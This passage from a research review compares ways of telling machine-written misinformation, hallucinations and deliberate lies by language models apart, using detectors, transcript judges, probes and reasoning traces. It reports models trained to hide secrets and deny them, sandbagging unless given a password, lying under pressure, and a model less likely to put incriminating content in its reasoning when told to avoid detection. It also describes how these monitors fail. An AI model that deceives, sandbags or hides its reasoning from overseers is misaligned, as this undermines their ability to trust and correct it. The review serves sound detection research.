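| What the detector had to separate | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Grover's true and false answers | 71% |
| Original articles and articles with 2 changed negations | 53% |
| Original articles and articles with 6 changed negations | 65% |
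| Original articles and articles with 10 changed negations | 65% |
| Answers by people and answers by Grover | 83% |
| Articles by people and articles ending in one sentence by GPT-2 | 95% |

The detector responded strongly to authorship and only weakly to falsity. Even the 71 percent accuracy overstates how well it detected falsity, because a single false statement made an answer count as false, and longer answers had more chances to contain one. A classifier given only the length of the answer reached 56 percent. On answers of up to ten words, the detector's accuracy fell to 62 percent.

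Schuster and colleagues conclude that people change their style when they write falsehoods but language models do not. Their data support a narrower claim. Grover's false answers were errors rather than attempts to mislead, and the researchers imagined a malicious user who would select and publish them. The experiment is therefore better evidence about hallucinations than about lies. The altered newspaper articles are still almost entirely by journalists, so they show that a few false statements barely change an article's style, whoever wrote it.

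Two volunteers also judged about 100 of Grover's answers. The one who worked from the text alone had an F1 score of 0.68, close to the detector's 0.71. The other, who could look things up, scored 0.84.

### Detectors that flag true stories by a machine

Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, trained detectors on real articles by people, fake articles by people and fake articles by ChatGPT. For the last group, they gave ChatGPT the title and description of an existing fake story and told it to make up the article. They then had ChatGPT paraphrase real articles and ran the detectors on the paraphrases.

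The table gives the share of celebrity news that each detector classified correctly. The last column shows the result after the researchers added paraphrased real articles to the training set.

| Detector | Real, by people | Fake, by people | Fake, by ChatGPT | Real, paraphrased by ChatGPT | Paraphrased, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 81% | 78% | 99.9% | 24% | 91% |
| BERT | 87% | 70% | 99.4% | 53% | 89% |
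| ELECTRA | 80% | 72% | 99.9% | 32% | 91% |
| ALBERT | 93% | 56% | 98.5% | 58% | 94% |
| DeBERTa | 93% | 68% | 99.9% | 38% | 94% |

RoBERTa classified 19 percent of the real articles as fake, but 76 percent of such articles after ChatGPT had reworded them. Because the reworded articles reported the same events, the increase was a response to authorship.

The training set made that response likely, because every ChatGPT article in it was fake. A classifier that learns to label anything ChatGPT wrote as fake makes no mistakes on such a set. For the same reason, the near-perfect scores on ChatGPT's fakes don't show that signs of human lying also apply to lies written by machines.

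Retraining largely removed the problem and also improved these five detectors' accuracy on human-written fakes by 6 to 10 points. But it may have introduced another shortcut. ChatGPT wrote its real articles by paraphrasing complete articles and its fake ones from a title and a short description, so a detector could learn to distinguish these two methods without learning anything about truth.

A cleaner test of transfer is to run a detector trained only on text by people on text by a model. In *Synthetic Lies*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this with false claims about COVID-19. They summarized the central claim, purpose and evidence of 250 representative examples of human misinformation, then had GPT-3 write a news item and an informal post from each summary. The detector, which had won a competition for spotting COVID-19 fake news on social media, missed 27 of GPT-3's 500 texts and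 2 of 500 written by people.

Detection was good in both cases, but the researchers counted all 1,000 texts as misinformation, so a program that labelled every text false would have scored 100 percent. Without true text by GPT-3 for comparison, we can't tell whether the detector recognised false claims or would have flagged anything GPT-3 wrote about the virus.

Some of the 27 misses may not be mistakes. GPT-3 sometimes corrected the claim it was supposed to spread, as in a post that ended by recommending masks and hand-washing, and 13 of the missed texts contained some accurate information. Official-sounding language may also have made a text look true to the detector, since 21 of the 27 mentioned authorities such as a government or the World Health Organization.

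Zhou and colleagues also compared the wording using LIWC. GPT-3's texts had 39 percent more emotion words than the human ones, 48 percent more words about thinking, 52 percent more tentative words and hardly any slang. Both sets repeat the same false stories, so these differences mainly reflect who wrote the texts. But the human texts are an unusual sample of lies. One reads like a fact-checker's note, describing a photo that people had shared with a claim about two dead Italian doctors. GPT-3 turned it into a death notice with condolences, which added emotion words.

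The result for tentative words doesn't hold in the celebrity news that Su and colleagues studied, where ChatGPT's fakes contained fewer hedges than fakes by people, and real articles contained the most. The two teams used different models and word lists, but a detector trained on one collection to associate hedging with machines would be wrong about the other.

### Readers and chatbots as judges

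In *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, Chen and Shu (2023) kept the false claims the same and changed the style. They had ChatGPT paraphrase false political stories written by people, rewrite them to be more convincing, or write a news story from their opening sentences. Ten online workers then judged samples of each version, as did GPT-4, which was given no training examples.

| Version of the false story | Workers called it false | GPT-4 called it false |
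|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.7% | 48.6% |
| Paraphrase | 38.4% | 41.7% |
| More convincing rewrite | 24.2% | 34.8% |
| New story from the opening | 21.4% | 22.0% |

Plain paraphrasing made little difference to how many false stories the workers caught. They caught far fewer of the rewrites that ChatGPT was told to make sound serious, calm and informative. But they caught the fewest of the stories that ChatGPT wrote from the opening sentences. That prompt didn't mention tone, so the tone instructions can't explain the whole effect. ChatGPT's ordinary news style, or details that it added, may also have made the stories more believable. GPT-4 caught only 4 to 5 percent of the false celebrity gossip stories in any version. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* also cites an experiment in which rewriting fake news in the style of reputable outlets lowered the F1 scores of leading detectors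 by up to 38 percent.

Chen and Shu conclude that machine-written misinformation can be harder to detect. But their collection contains no true stories, so it can't show whether readers became worse at telling true from false or just more trusting. Llama's rewrites of personal stories had the second effect on a classifier, making both true and invented stories look truthful.

Su and colleagues' detectors, by contrast, too often labelled ChatGPT's text as fake. The difference probably arose because all the ChatGPT text in their training data was fake, whereas GPT-4 had to rely on general patterns in how credible news is written. In both studies, changing the style changed the verdict even though the facts stayed the same.

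### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Some newer detectors of machine-written fake news still detect whether a machine wrote the text rather than whether it is false. *Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection* (2025) presents a detector that beat its closest competitors by 2 to 4 points on news written by three older models. The paper attributes this lead to features that distinguish human from machine news.

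Jaeger, Ibeneye and colleagues (2026), in *Human vs. Machine Deception*, had ChatGPT rewrite 500 fake news articles while keeping their false claims. Their best classifier told the two versions apart with 96 percent accuracy. A single measure of reading difficulty, the Coleman–Liau index, had an AUC of 0.95 on its own:

index = 0.0588 × (letters per 100 words) − 0.296 × (sentences per 100 words) − 15.8

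The readability index rises with longer words and sentences. ChatGPT's versions scored lower, so they were easier to read, and Su and colleagues found the same for celebrity news. But ChatGPT's hotel reviews were much harder to read than those by people. Emotion words clearly separated ChatGPT's reviews from the guests' but barely helped distinguish the two versions of Jaeger and colleagues' articles. The claims were equally false in both versions, so these are differences in authorship, and even they change with the genre.

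*Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025) reports how well detectors found false claims after a language model had paraphrased them. Detectors based on language models did very well on claims about COVID-19 but gave inconsistent results on LIAR, a collection of short political statements. A detector that still works after paraphrasing can't depend entirely on the original writer's style. It may have learned which claims about the virus tend to be false, which would help less with political statements on many subjects.

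The most recent of these tests also suggests that content affects detection. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026), in *Many Ways to Be Fake*, generated 6,798 fake news articles, most of them with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, using claims from the fact-checking site Snopes. Some articles were entirely invented, while others mixed accurate facts with small distortions or put a true claim in a false context. Advanced reasoning models detected nearly all the entirely invented articles but were unreliable on the mixed ones.

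Machine authorship can't explain that gap, because models wrote all the articles. The detectors were also language models, and they may have used information from their training to identify invented events as false or implausible. That would be closer to fact-checking from memory than to analyzing style, and it works less well when most of an article is accurate. The collection contains only fake articles, so it can't be used to measure how often the detectors would label true news by GPT-5-mini as fake.

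### Whether wording reveals a hallucination

Many false statements by chatbots are errors that nobody asked for. When Chen and Shu told ChatGPT only to write a piece of news, it made up names, dates and quotations. The workers recognised 9.6 percent of these stories as false, and GPT-4 recognised 10 percent. Fluency does not help readers detect such errors, because a wrong date does not make a sentence read less smoothly.

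Hedging is a more promising sign, since a model with little information might write "I think" or "it might be". Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested this on five models that anyone can download. They asked 142 factual questions, once in full and once without a crucial detail. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Raters marked whether each answer was correct and whether it contained a hedge.

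| Model | Wrong answers to full questions | Wrong answers to incomplete questions | Wrong answers without a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.7% | 60.0% | 80.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6% | 50.0% | 60.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40.0% | 55.7% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 34.5% | 50.5% | 71.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 40.7% | 43.5% | 82.5% |

The first two columns leave out cases where the model asked for clarification or declined to answer. Across the five models, 24.7 percent of the wrong answers contained a hedge, compared with 11.1 percent of the right ones. For a sign that is either present or absent, the AUC is

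½ + (0.247 − 0.111) / 2 = 0.57.

Sadi and colleagues used a scale with three levels of certainty and got 0.56. About 44 percent of all the answers were wrong, and ignoring every hedged answer would only lower that to 40 percent.

All five models gave most of their wrong answers without a hedge. Gemma 4 hedged 39 percent of its wrong answers and Nemotron hedged 17.5 percent, so the absence of a hedge is a weaker sign that the answer is correct when it comes from Nemotron.

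The incomplete questions are the most informative part of the experiment because they give a model good reason to hedge or ask for clarification, as when a question doesn't specify which chief the user means. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer in about a third of these cases. In the rest, they mostly guessed. They hedged 27.3 percent of their wrong guesses, compared with 22.3 percent of their wrong answers to full questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

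The instructions to answer accurately and concisely may have discouraged the models from hedging. Sadi and colleagues also cite an argument by Kalai and colleagues that common tests of accuracy encourage guessing. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a guess with a 20 percent chance of being right scores 0.2 on average, more than "I don't know".

How much a text hedges also depends on whether a person or a language model wrote it. In the quiz experiment from *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, people giving advice used hedging words about 40 percent more often than the models did. Readers who judge a chatbot's certainty by human standards may therefore overestimate it.

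A model's uncertainty may be easier to find in its token probabilities than in its wording. *CrossHallu* (2026) compared hallucinated and correct answers by six models and found differences in the entropy of these probabilities. A reader who sees only the finished answer doesn't have these probabilities.

### Why a sign of error is not a sign of lying

A hedge can be a sign of error because it sometimes reflects a lack of information. A chatbot that sells used cars but has never received the inspection report might write, "I think the gearbox is fine." If it has the report and lies about the cracked gearbox, it can write without hedging, "The gearbox is in perfect order." A detector that looks for uncertainty would miss this lie, even though it would catch the guess.

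A lying model may still hedge, but for another reason, such as playing a role. *RogueAI* (2026) describes a game in Italian in which a player questions agents instructed to be either truthful or deceptive. Over 415 sessions, the deceptive agents gave shorter answers and hedged more often. They also asked the player 0.36 questions per answer, compared with 0.12 for the truthful agents, which looks like an attempt to deflect. Because the agents had been assigned a deceptive role, they may have been imitating an evasive suspect. A model that lies to make a sale might sound more definite.

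The word "probably" in a chatbot's answer could therefore come from ignorance, evasion or honest caution. In Sadi and colleagues' data, 36 percent of the hedged answers were correct, so a reader who took hedging as a sign of lying would often distrust a correct answer.

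## Judging a model's honesty from its output

Suppose two language models work as office assistants, and each reports "The file was saved" after a save that failed. The first model missed the error message, so its report is a hallucination. The second model's answers elsewhere show that it registered the failure, so its report is a strategic lie.

A detector that uses only the sentence gives both models the same score, because the same input gives the same result. This applies to a count of pronouns, a classifier with thousands of features, and any future detector. On a collection of such pairs, the AUC would be exactly 0.5.

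A sentence can still change the odds of a lie if its wording is more common in lies than in errors. Bayes' rule gives

P(lie | text) / P(error | text) = [P(text | lie) / P(text | error)] × [P(lie) / P(error)]

If the sentence "The file was saved" appeared twice as often in lies as in errors, reading it would double the odds that it was a lie rather than an error. Deception cues in human text work this way, though weakly. They could work on a model's text only if lying changed the model's choice of words, and comparisons of models' lies with their own truthful text have found little consistent change. Wording that is equally common in lies and errors doesn't help a reader tell them apart.

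### Identical replies with different scores

EleutherAI, a research group that entered a lie-detection contest in July 2026, ran a test that seems to break this rule. The group asked Google's Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions, five times each, and kept 60 it always answered correctly and 60 it always got wrong. After each of these questions, they placed the same reply: "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The reply was false for the questions Gemma had answered correctly and true for the others.

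Three language models then judged whether each reply was a lie, with AUCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Since the replies were identical, the judges must have got their information from the questions, which they also saw. Models learn from overlapping text, so they can often answer the same questions. Whether a small judge, Qwen 3.5 9B, could answer a question itself predicted whether the reply was a lie, with an AUC of about 0.82. When the researchers compared only questions that this judge could answer, or only questions that it couldn't, its verdicts were no longer distinguishable from chance.

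The judges were therefore estimating what a model is likely to know. That helps with trivia, but it wouldn't help with the failed save, because only the assistant saw the error message.

A user who can collect more output from the two assistants can better judge their honesty. In a new session, the user could ask each assistant to summarise the same log, as the used-car model summarised its inspection report. A detector could then use any difference between the summaries. Researchers have tried several ways of collecting this extra output.

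### Unrelated questions after a suspected lie

Pacchiardi and colleagues tested an early method in *How to Catch an AI Liar*. After a suspected lie, they asked the model 48 fixed yes-or-no questions, each from the same point in the conversation so that one answer couldn't affect the next. Some questions were about lying, such as whether lying sometimes feels good. Others were factual, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia, and 14 had no clear answer or made no sense.

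A logistic regression turned the answers into a probability:

P(lie) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₄₈x₄₈))

Each x records the answer to one question, and the weights w are fitted to examples of lies and truthful answers by GPT-3.5. One can use the method without knowing whether the suspected lie is false.

The detector was almost perfect on new questions to GPT-3.5. Its AUC fell to 0.76 when GPT-3.5 lied to reach a goal, such as selling a phone with a poor battery, and to 0.42, worse than guessing, when the model adopted a wrong answer the user had suggested. Using the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the answers themselves raised the 0.42 to 0.74. Transfer to other models was uneven, with AUCs from 0.46 to 1.00 on five versions of a small Llama model that the researchers had trained to lie.

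In one check, the researchers took models that were answering truthfully and replaced their correct answers with false ones. The detector still gave a low probability of lying. The same false sentence could therefore get a low score in a truthful model's conversation and a high score in a lying model's, because the models answered the later questions differently.

But those answers mostly reflected what the model would do next. The detector's score correlated at 0.84 to 0.96 with the probability that the model would lie again, and it could flag a model that had been told to lie but hadn't yet lied. The detector measures whether a model is currently inclined to lie, which doesn't establish that a particular sentence was a lie.

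### The same question with and without pressure

A more direct method is to ask the model about the same fact when it has no reason to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,500 scenarios. Each scenario pairs a pressure prompt, which gives the model a reason to make a false statement, with neutral prompts about the same fact.

The researchers asked the neutral question three times, and for yes-or-no facts they added two indirect questions. If the answers agreed, they took the shared answer as the model's belief. Another language model converted every reply into a value, such as "saved" or "not saved", and a program compared the belief with what the model said under pressure. Evasive replies and inconsistent beliefs did not count as lies.

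Applied to the office assistants, the method would give these results:

| What happened to the file | Neutral answer | Statement under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved | Saved | Saved | Honest and accurate |
| Not saved | Saved | Saved | Honest error |
| Not saved | Not saved | Saved | Lie |
| Saved | Not saved | Saved | Lie, although the statement is true |

Ren and colleagues list lie rates for ten models, ranging from 26.6 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 percent for xAI's Grok 2. Models trained with more computation scored higher on factual knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower on honesty (−0.60). Newer models have since replaced all ten, so the rates are mainly of historical interest, but later studies of lie detection reuse both the scenarios and the comparison.

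To check their labels, Ren and colleagues reviewed 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automated label in 86.4 percent of cases. They also took GPT-4o out of its role after each answer and asked whether the answer had been true. Its replies matched the labels 83.6 percent of the time. Both checks support the method, but if about one label in seven is wrong, a perfect lie detector will appear only about 86 percent accurate on this data.

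Role-play makes it harder to tell whether a model is lying. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) describe a model acting as a spokesperson for a drug company. The company has recalled a painkiller because of possible contamination, but the manager wants to talk about a packaging defect. When a customer asks about the recall, the model blames the packaging. It may be lying, or it may be writing what such a spokesperson would write. Ren and colleagues designed such scenarios so that the statement could mislead someone, but did not test whether the model intended to mislead.

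The difference hardly matters to the customer, since the statement is misleading either way. It matters more for research on deception cues, because a role can affect the wording.

The method also requires access to the same model under neutral conditions. Someone who reads a suspicious advert online usually doesn't know which model wrote it or what instructions the model had.

### Language models as judges of transcripts

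Another approach is to show a whole conversation to a language model and ask whether it contains a lie. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this at Anthropic in five situations where versions of Claude were dishonest. Two used Claude Sonnet 3.7 as released. In one, the model answered multiple-choice questions correctly when they were neutral but incorrectly when the user seemed to want the answer for something harmful. The other three situations used models that researchers had trained to conceal something. One of these models followed instructions written in a simple cipher, then denied knowing about them.

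The researchers counted a statement as a lie if the model believed it was false, whether or not the model meant to deceive. They gave the detectors no labelled examples from the five situations, because a developer looking for unknown lies wouldn't have any.

Quoting a conversation back to the model that produced it and asking whether it contained false statements gave an average AUC of 0.82. Even models that had learned to lie about something could often identify the lie this way. The best method, with an AUC of 0.88, first trained the model to be honest on unrelated examples, such as a car adviser that admits to playing down a brake problem.

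This extra training also raised the models' rate of honest responses in the five situations from 27 to 52 percent. The examples contained no facts about the situations, so the additional correct answers must have come from information the models already had. This is further evidence that many of the original answers were not simple mistakes.

Hopkins and colleagues found that models detected lies better when asked whether the AI in a transcript had lied than when asked "Did you lie?" They suggest that a model may stay in its role when questioned directly. Larger models were generally better judges. Qwen3-235B reached AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99 without special training, whereas Gemma 3 27B ranged from 0.46 to 0.80 depending on the lie and the question.

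A detector with a high AUC still produces many false alarms if lies are rare. Most of the detectors that Wang and colleagues tested flagged about 5 percent of ordinary chatbot replies. If 1 percent of such replies were lies and a detector caught all of them, only one flagged reply in five would be a lie. Some of the others would be genuine errors, which Wang and colleagues count as dishonest if the model can recognise them as errors. This is a sensible choice for a developer who wants to find bad answers, but it blurs the distinction between lies and mistakes.

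Much of a judge's success may come from checking facts. In EleutherAI's best text-only detector, a judge first answered the user's question without seeing the reply, then rewrote the reply as a list of factual claims and decided whether any was false or misleading. The detector's mean AUC on the contest's validation data was 0.926. Many of the lies in the contest's development data were false statements about general knowledge, such as attributing the *Aeneid* to Ovid. A judge that can identify the poem's author can reject that statement without determining whether the error was deliberate, so it would also reject an honest mistake.

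### Model judges of people

Facts help less when a person describes a private experience, and models then tend to judge the account true. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock found that models judged 67 to 99 percent of messages to be true. A judge with no skill that accepts 90 percent of messages as true will be right about 90 percent of the truths and 10 percent of the lies. Its overall accuracy will be 50 percent if half of the messages are lies, but will look impressive if most are true.

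An AI judge's bias towards answering "lie" or "truth" depends on the material. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (2025), Markowitz and Levine found that AI judges leaned towards "lie" in some experiments but towards "truth" when people described their friends. The instructions can also shift the bias. Velutharambath and colleagues found that one prompt made Mistral-7B call nearly every opinion deceptive. A "truthful" verdict from a model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the model gives that verdict to lies.

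### Detectors that read activations

Two models that write the same sentence may still compute it differently. Activations are a model's internal vectors. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the activations of lying and honest models. The simplest kind calculates

score = w · h + b

where h is an activation vector and w and b come from labelled examples. The limit on judging a single sentence doesn't apply to a probe, because h can differ when the words are the same. In the experiments by Huan and colleagues, lying on instruction did involve extra processing.

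At the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared probes with other detectors in *Did you lie?*. They first tested them on trivia questions that a model could answer correctly, using prompts that encouraged either honesty or lying. They then tested them on 13 models they had trained to hold a secret and deny it.

One of these models had learned that the user was a woman. It used the feminine forms "allée" and "contente" when it translated a sentence about a trip to a bakery into French, but when asked directly, it denied having any information about the user's gender. The French grammar is useful evidence because the translation request had nothing to do with the secret. The newer of the experiment's two base models applied the gender it had been taught in 78 percent of unfamiliar tasks.

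The table shows median results for three detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
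| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The last row shows an updated version of the 2023 method that uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no". It does well on prompted lies but is no better than guessing on trained ones.

The first probe still ranked a trained lie above an honest answer 75 percent of the time, but its classifications were close to guesses because the cut-off didn't suit these responses. Cooney and colleagues had set it so that each detector would flag 1 percent of ordinary replies, and the new lies and honest answers scored in a different range. Someone with labelled examples could move the cut-off, but a developer looking for an unknown secret has no such examples.

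To test whether training caused the drop, the researchers gave the gender secret to ordinary models in a prompt. The probe on the answer and the test using unrelated questions still performed near chance, so both seem to fail on this kind of secret however a model acquires it. The probe on the reply to "did you lie?" reached 0.85, which suggests that training a model to keep the secret weakened that probe.

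Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that a probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive answers while flagging 1 percent of honest ones. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in how the released code set the cut-off. After they corrected it, the share of deceptive answers caught fell to 73.2 percent.

Other teams have also had trouble with probes. Wang and colleagues stopped working on probes for true and false statements after poor early results. EleutherAI tested five probes on a wide range of data and found that each one scored lies lower than honest answers on at least one dataset. One of the contest's standard probes had an AUC of 0.99 on one set of replies by a Qwen model and 0.48 on another.

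Activations can still contain useful information about a particular task. In a smaller Claude model, Wang and colleagues found an internal feature that responded to the correct answer in multiple-choice questions. A detector based on this feature perfectly identified the wrong answers to apparently harmful questions. However, it would be no use on a conversation without answer options, because it relied on a signal for the correct choice.

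### Results on new models and new kinds of lie

Newer and larger language models have generally been better at judging transcripts. Cooney and colleagues tested their four detectors on 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, and all four were better at detecting prompted lies by more capable models. They retrained each probe for each model, so this doesn't show that a probe trained on one model works on another. EleutherAI had Qwen 3.5 27B judge its own conversations as though another model had written them. This worked well, but it failed with Gemma and Nemotron models.

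Lie detection methods have more trouble when the type of lie changes. In 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues built *Liars' Bench* to test this, combining lies that models were instructed to tell with lies they had learned to tell in training. Cooney and colleagues report that probes and the unrelated-questions method both performed near chance in many of its settings.

Hopkins and colleagues tried to solve the problem with more varied training data. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings, including factual lies, flattery and deliberately poor performance. They then trained Gemma 3 models to recognise half of the lie types and tested them on the other half.

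The detector's AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of deception it was trained on, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types, barely better than asking an untrained model. Training on false claims of inability in one task helped it detect deliberately bad chess moves, while training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors learned the surface features of each setting. Detectors of human lies have the same weakness.

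Text-only judges can also do well on one dataset and poorly on another. In EleutherAI's contest, a simple judge had AUCs of 0.95 to 0.97 on one validation set but only 0.53 to 0.61 on the other. EleutherAI's text-only method scored 0.86 to 0.92 on the second set, and adding signals from inside the model raised its overall mean only from 0.926 to 0.945. These scores may be too high because teams could submit repeatedly against the same validation data. The organisers had not yet announced results on hidden test data when EleutherAI described its methods.

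On present evidence, a capable judge with access to the conversation is the most dependable of these methods, as long as the lie is about something it can check. In theory, probes are better suited to detecting what the model represents as true, but so far their results vary too much with the kind of lie.

### Uncertain labels

Some of these failures may come from wrong labels. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their examples with full background information, about 25 percent of the labels changed, including 46 percent of those for one type of flattery.

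A model trained to claim that the sky is green may still represent it as blue, in which case it is lying. But it may now represent the sky as green, or may only have learned to produce the sentence. In those two cases, a detector that labels the claim honest could be right even though the benchmark marks it wrong. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven existing families of models trained for testing lie detectors and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

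It can also be hard to tell whether a model's false explanation of its own answer is a lie. Hopkins and colleagues showed models examples in which a star marked the correct answer, then put the star next to a wrong one. A model that chose the starred answer often justified it with plausible reasons about the subject and didn't mention the star. The researchers first labelled such explanations as lies, but they acknowledge that the model may have had no access to the reason for its choice. In that case, it made up an explanation without hiding anything.

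To label a lie reliably, researchers need other evidence of what the model represents as true, and that evidence is itself a way of detecting the lie. Test collections therefore tend to leave out lies that no available method can reveal. A detector's accuracy on such a collection is weak evidence of its accuracy on the missing lies.

### Written reasoning

Readers can use a model's written reasoning to tell an error from a lie when the final answers are identical. If the second office assistant writes in its trace that the save failed and then reports success, that is strong evidence that the false report was not a simple mistake. The model with the gender secret likewise wrote in its trace that the user was female and that it should deny knowing this.

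Cooney and colleagues had GPT-5.5 Pro read the traces and answers of their trained models. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, well above the three other detectors. However, the researchers had also used the traces to confirm the secrets, and had removed conversations in which the trace showed no clear sign of the belief, so the remaining conversations were bound to favor a judge that reads traces.

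Wang and colleagues found a much smaller benefit. Showing the traces to a judge raised its AUC from 0.95 to 0.96 on scenarios from MASK, from 0.80 to 0.84 on the model with coded instructions, and from 0.64 to 0.66 on a model trained to do worse at mathematics unless given a password. Only the MASK score had little room to improve.

A trace with no sign of a lie is weaker evidence of honesty than an admission in the trace is of lying. The model may have been honest, or the relevant computation may never have been written down. The justifications that left out the star show that a plausible explanation can omit the main influence on an answer.

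OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. These findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to avoid detection, so they don't show how often its reasoning is misleading in normal use.

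OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. Cleaner traces could therefore reflect better behaviour, less revealing reasoning or both, and the traces alone can't show which. OpenAI still treats readable reasoning as a core goal, but concludes that developers also need other ways to audit models.

Astra's design has added to the concern because it uses looped transformers, which pass text through the same layers more than once and so let a model do more of its work without writing anything down (Fortune, 2026). Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further, until people can no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard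 for keeping reasoning open to monitoring.
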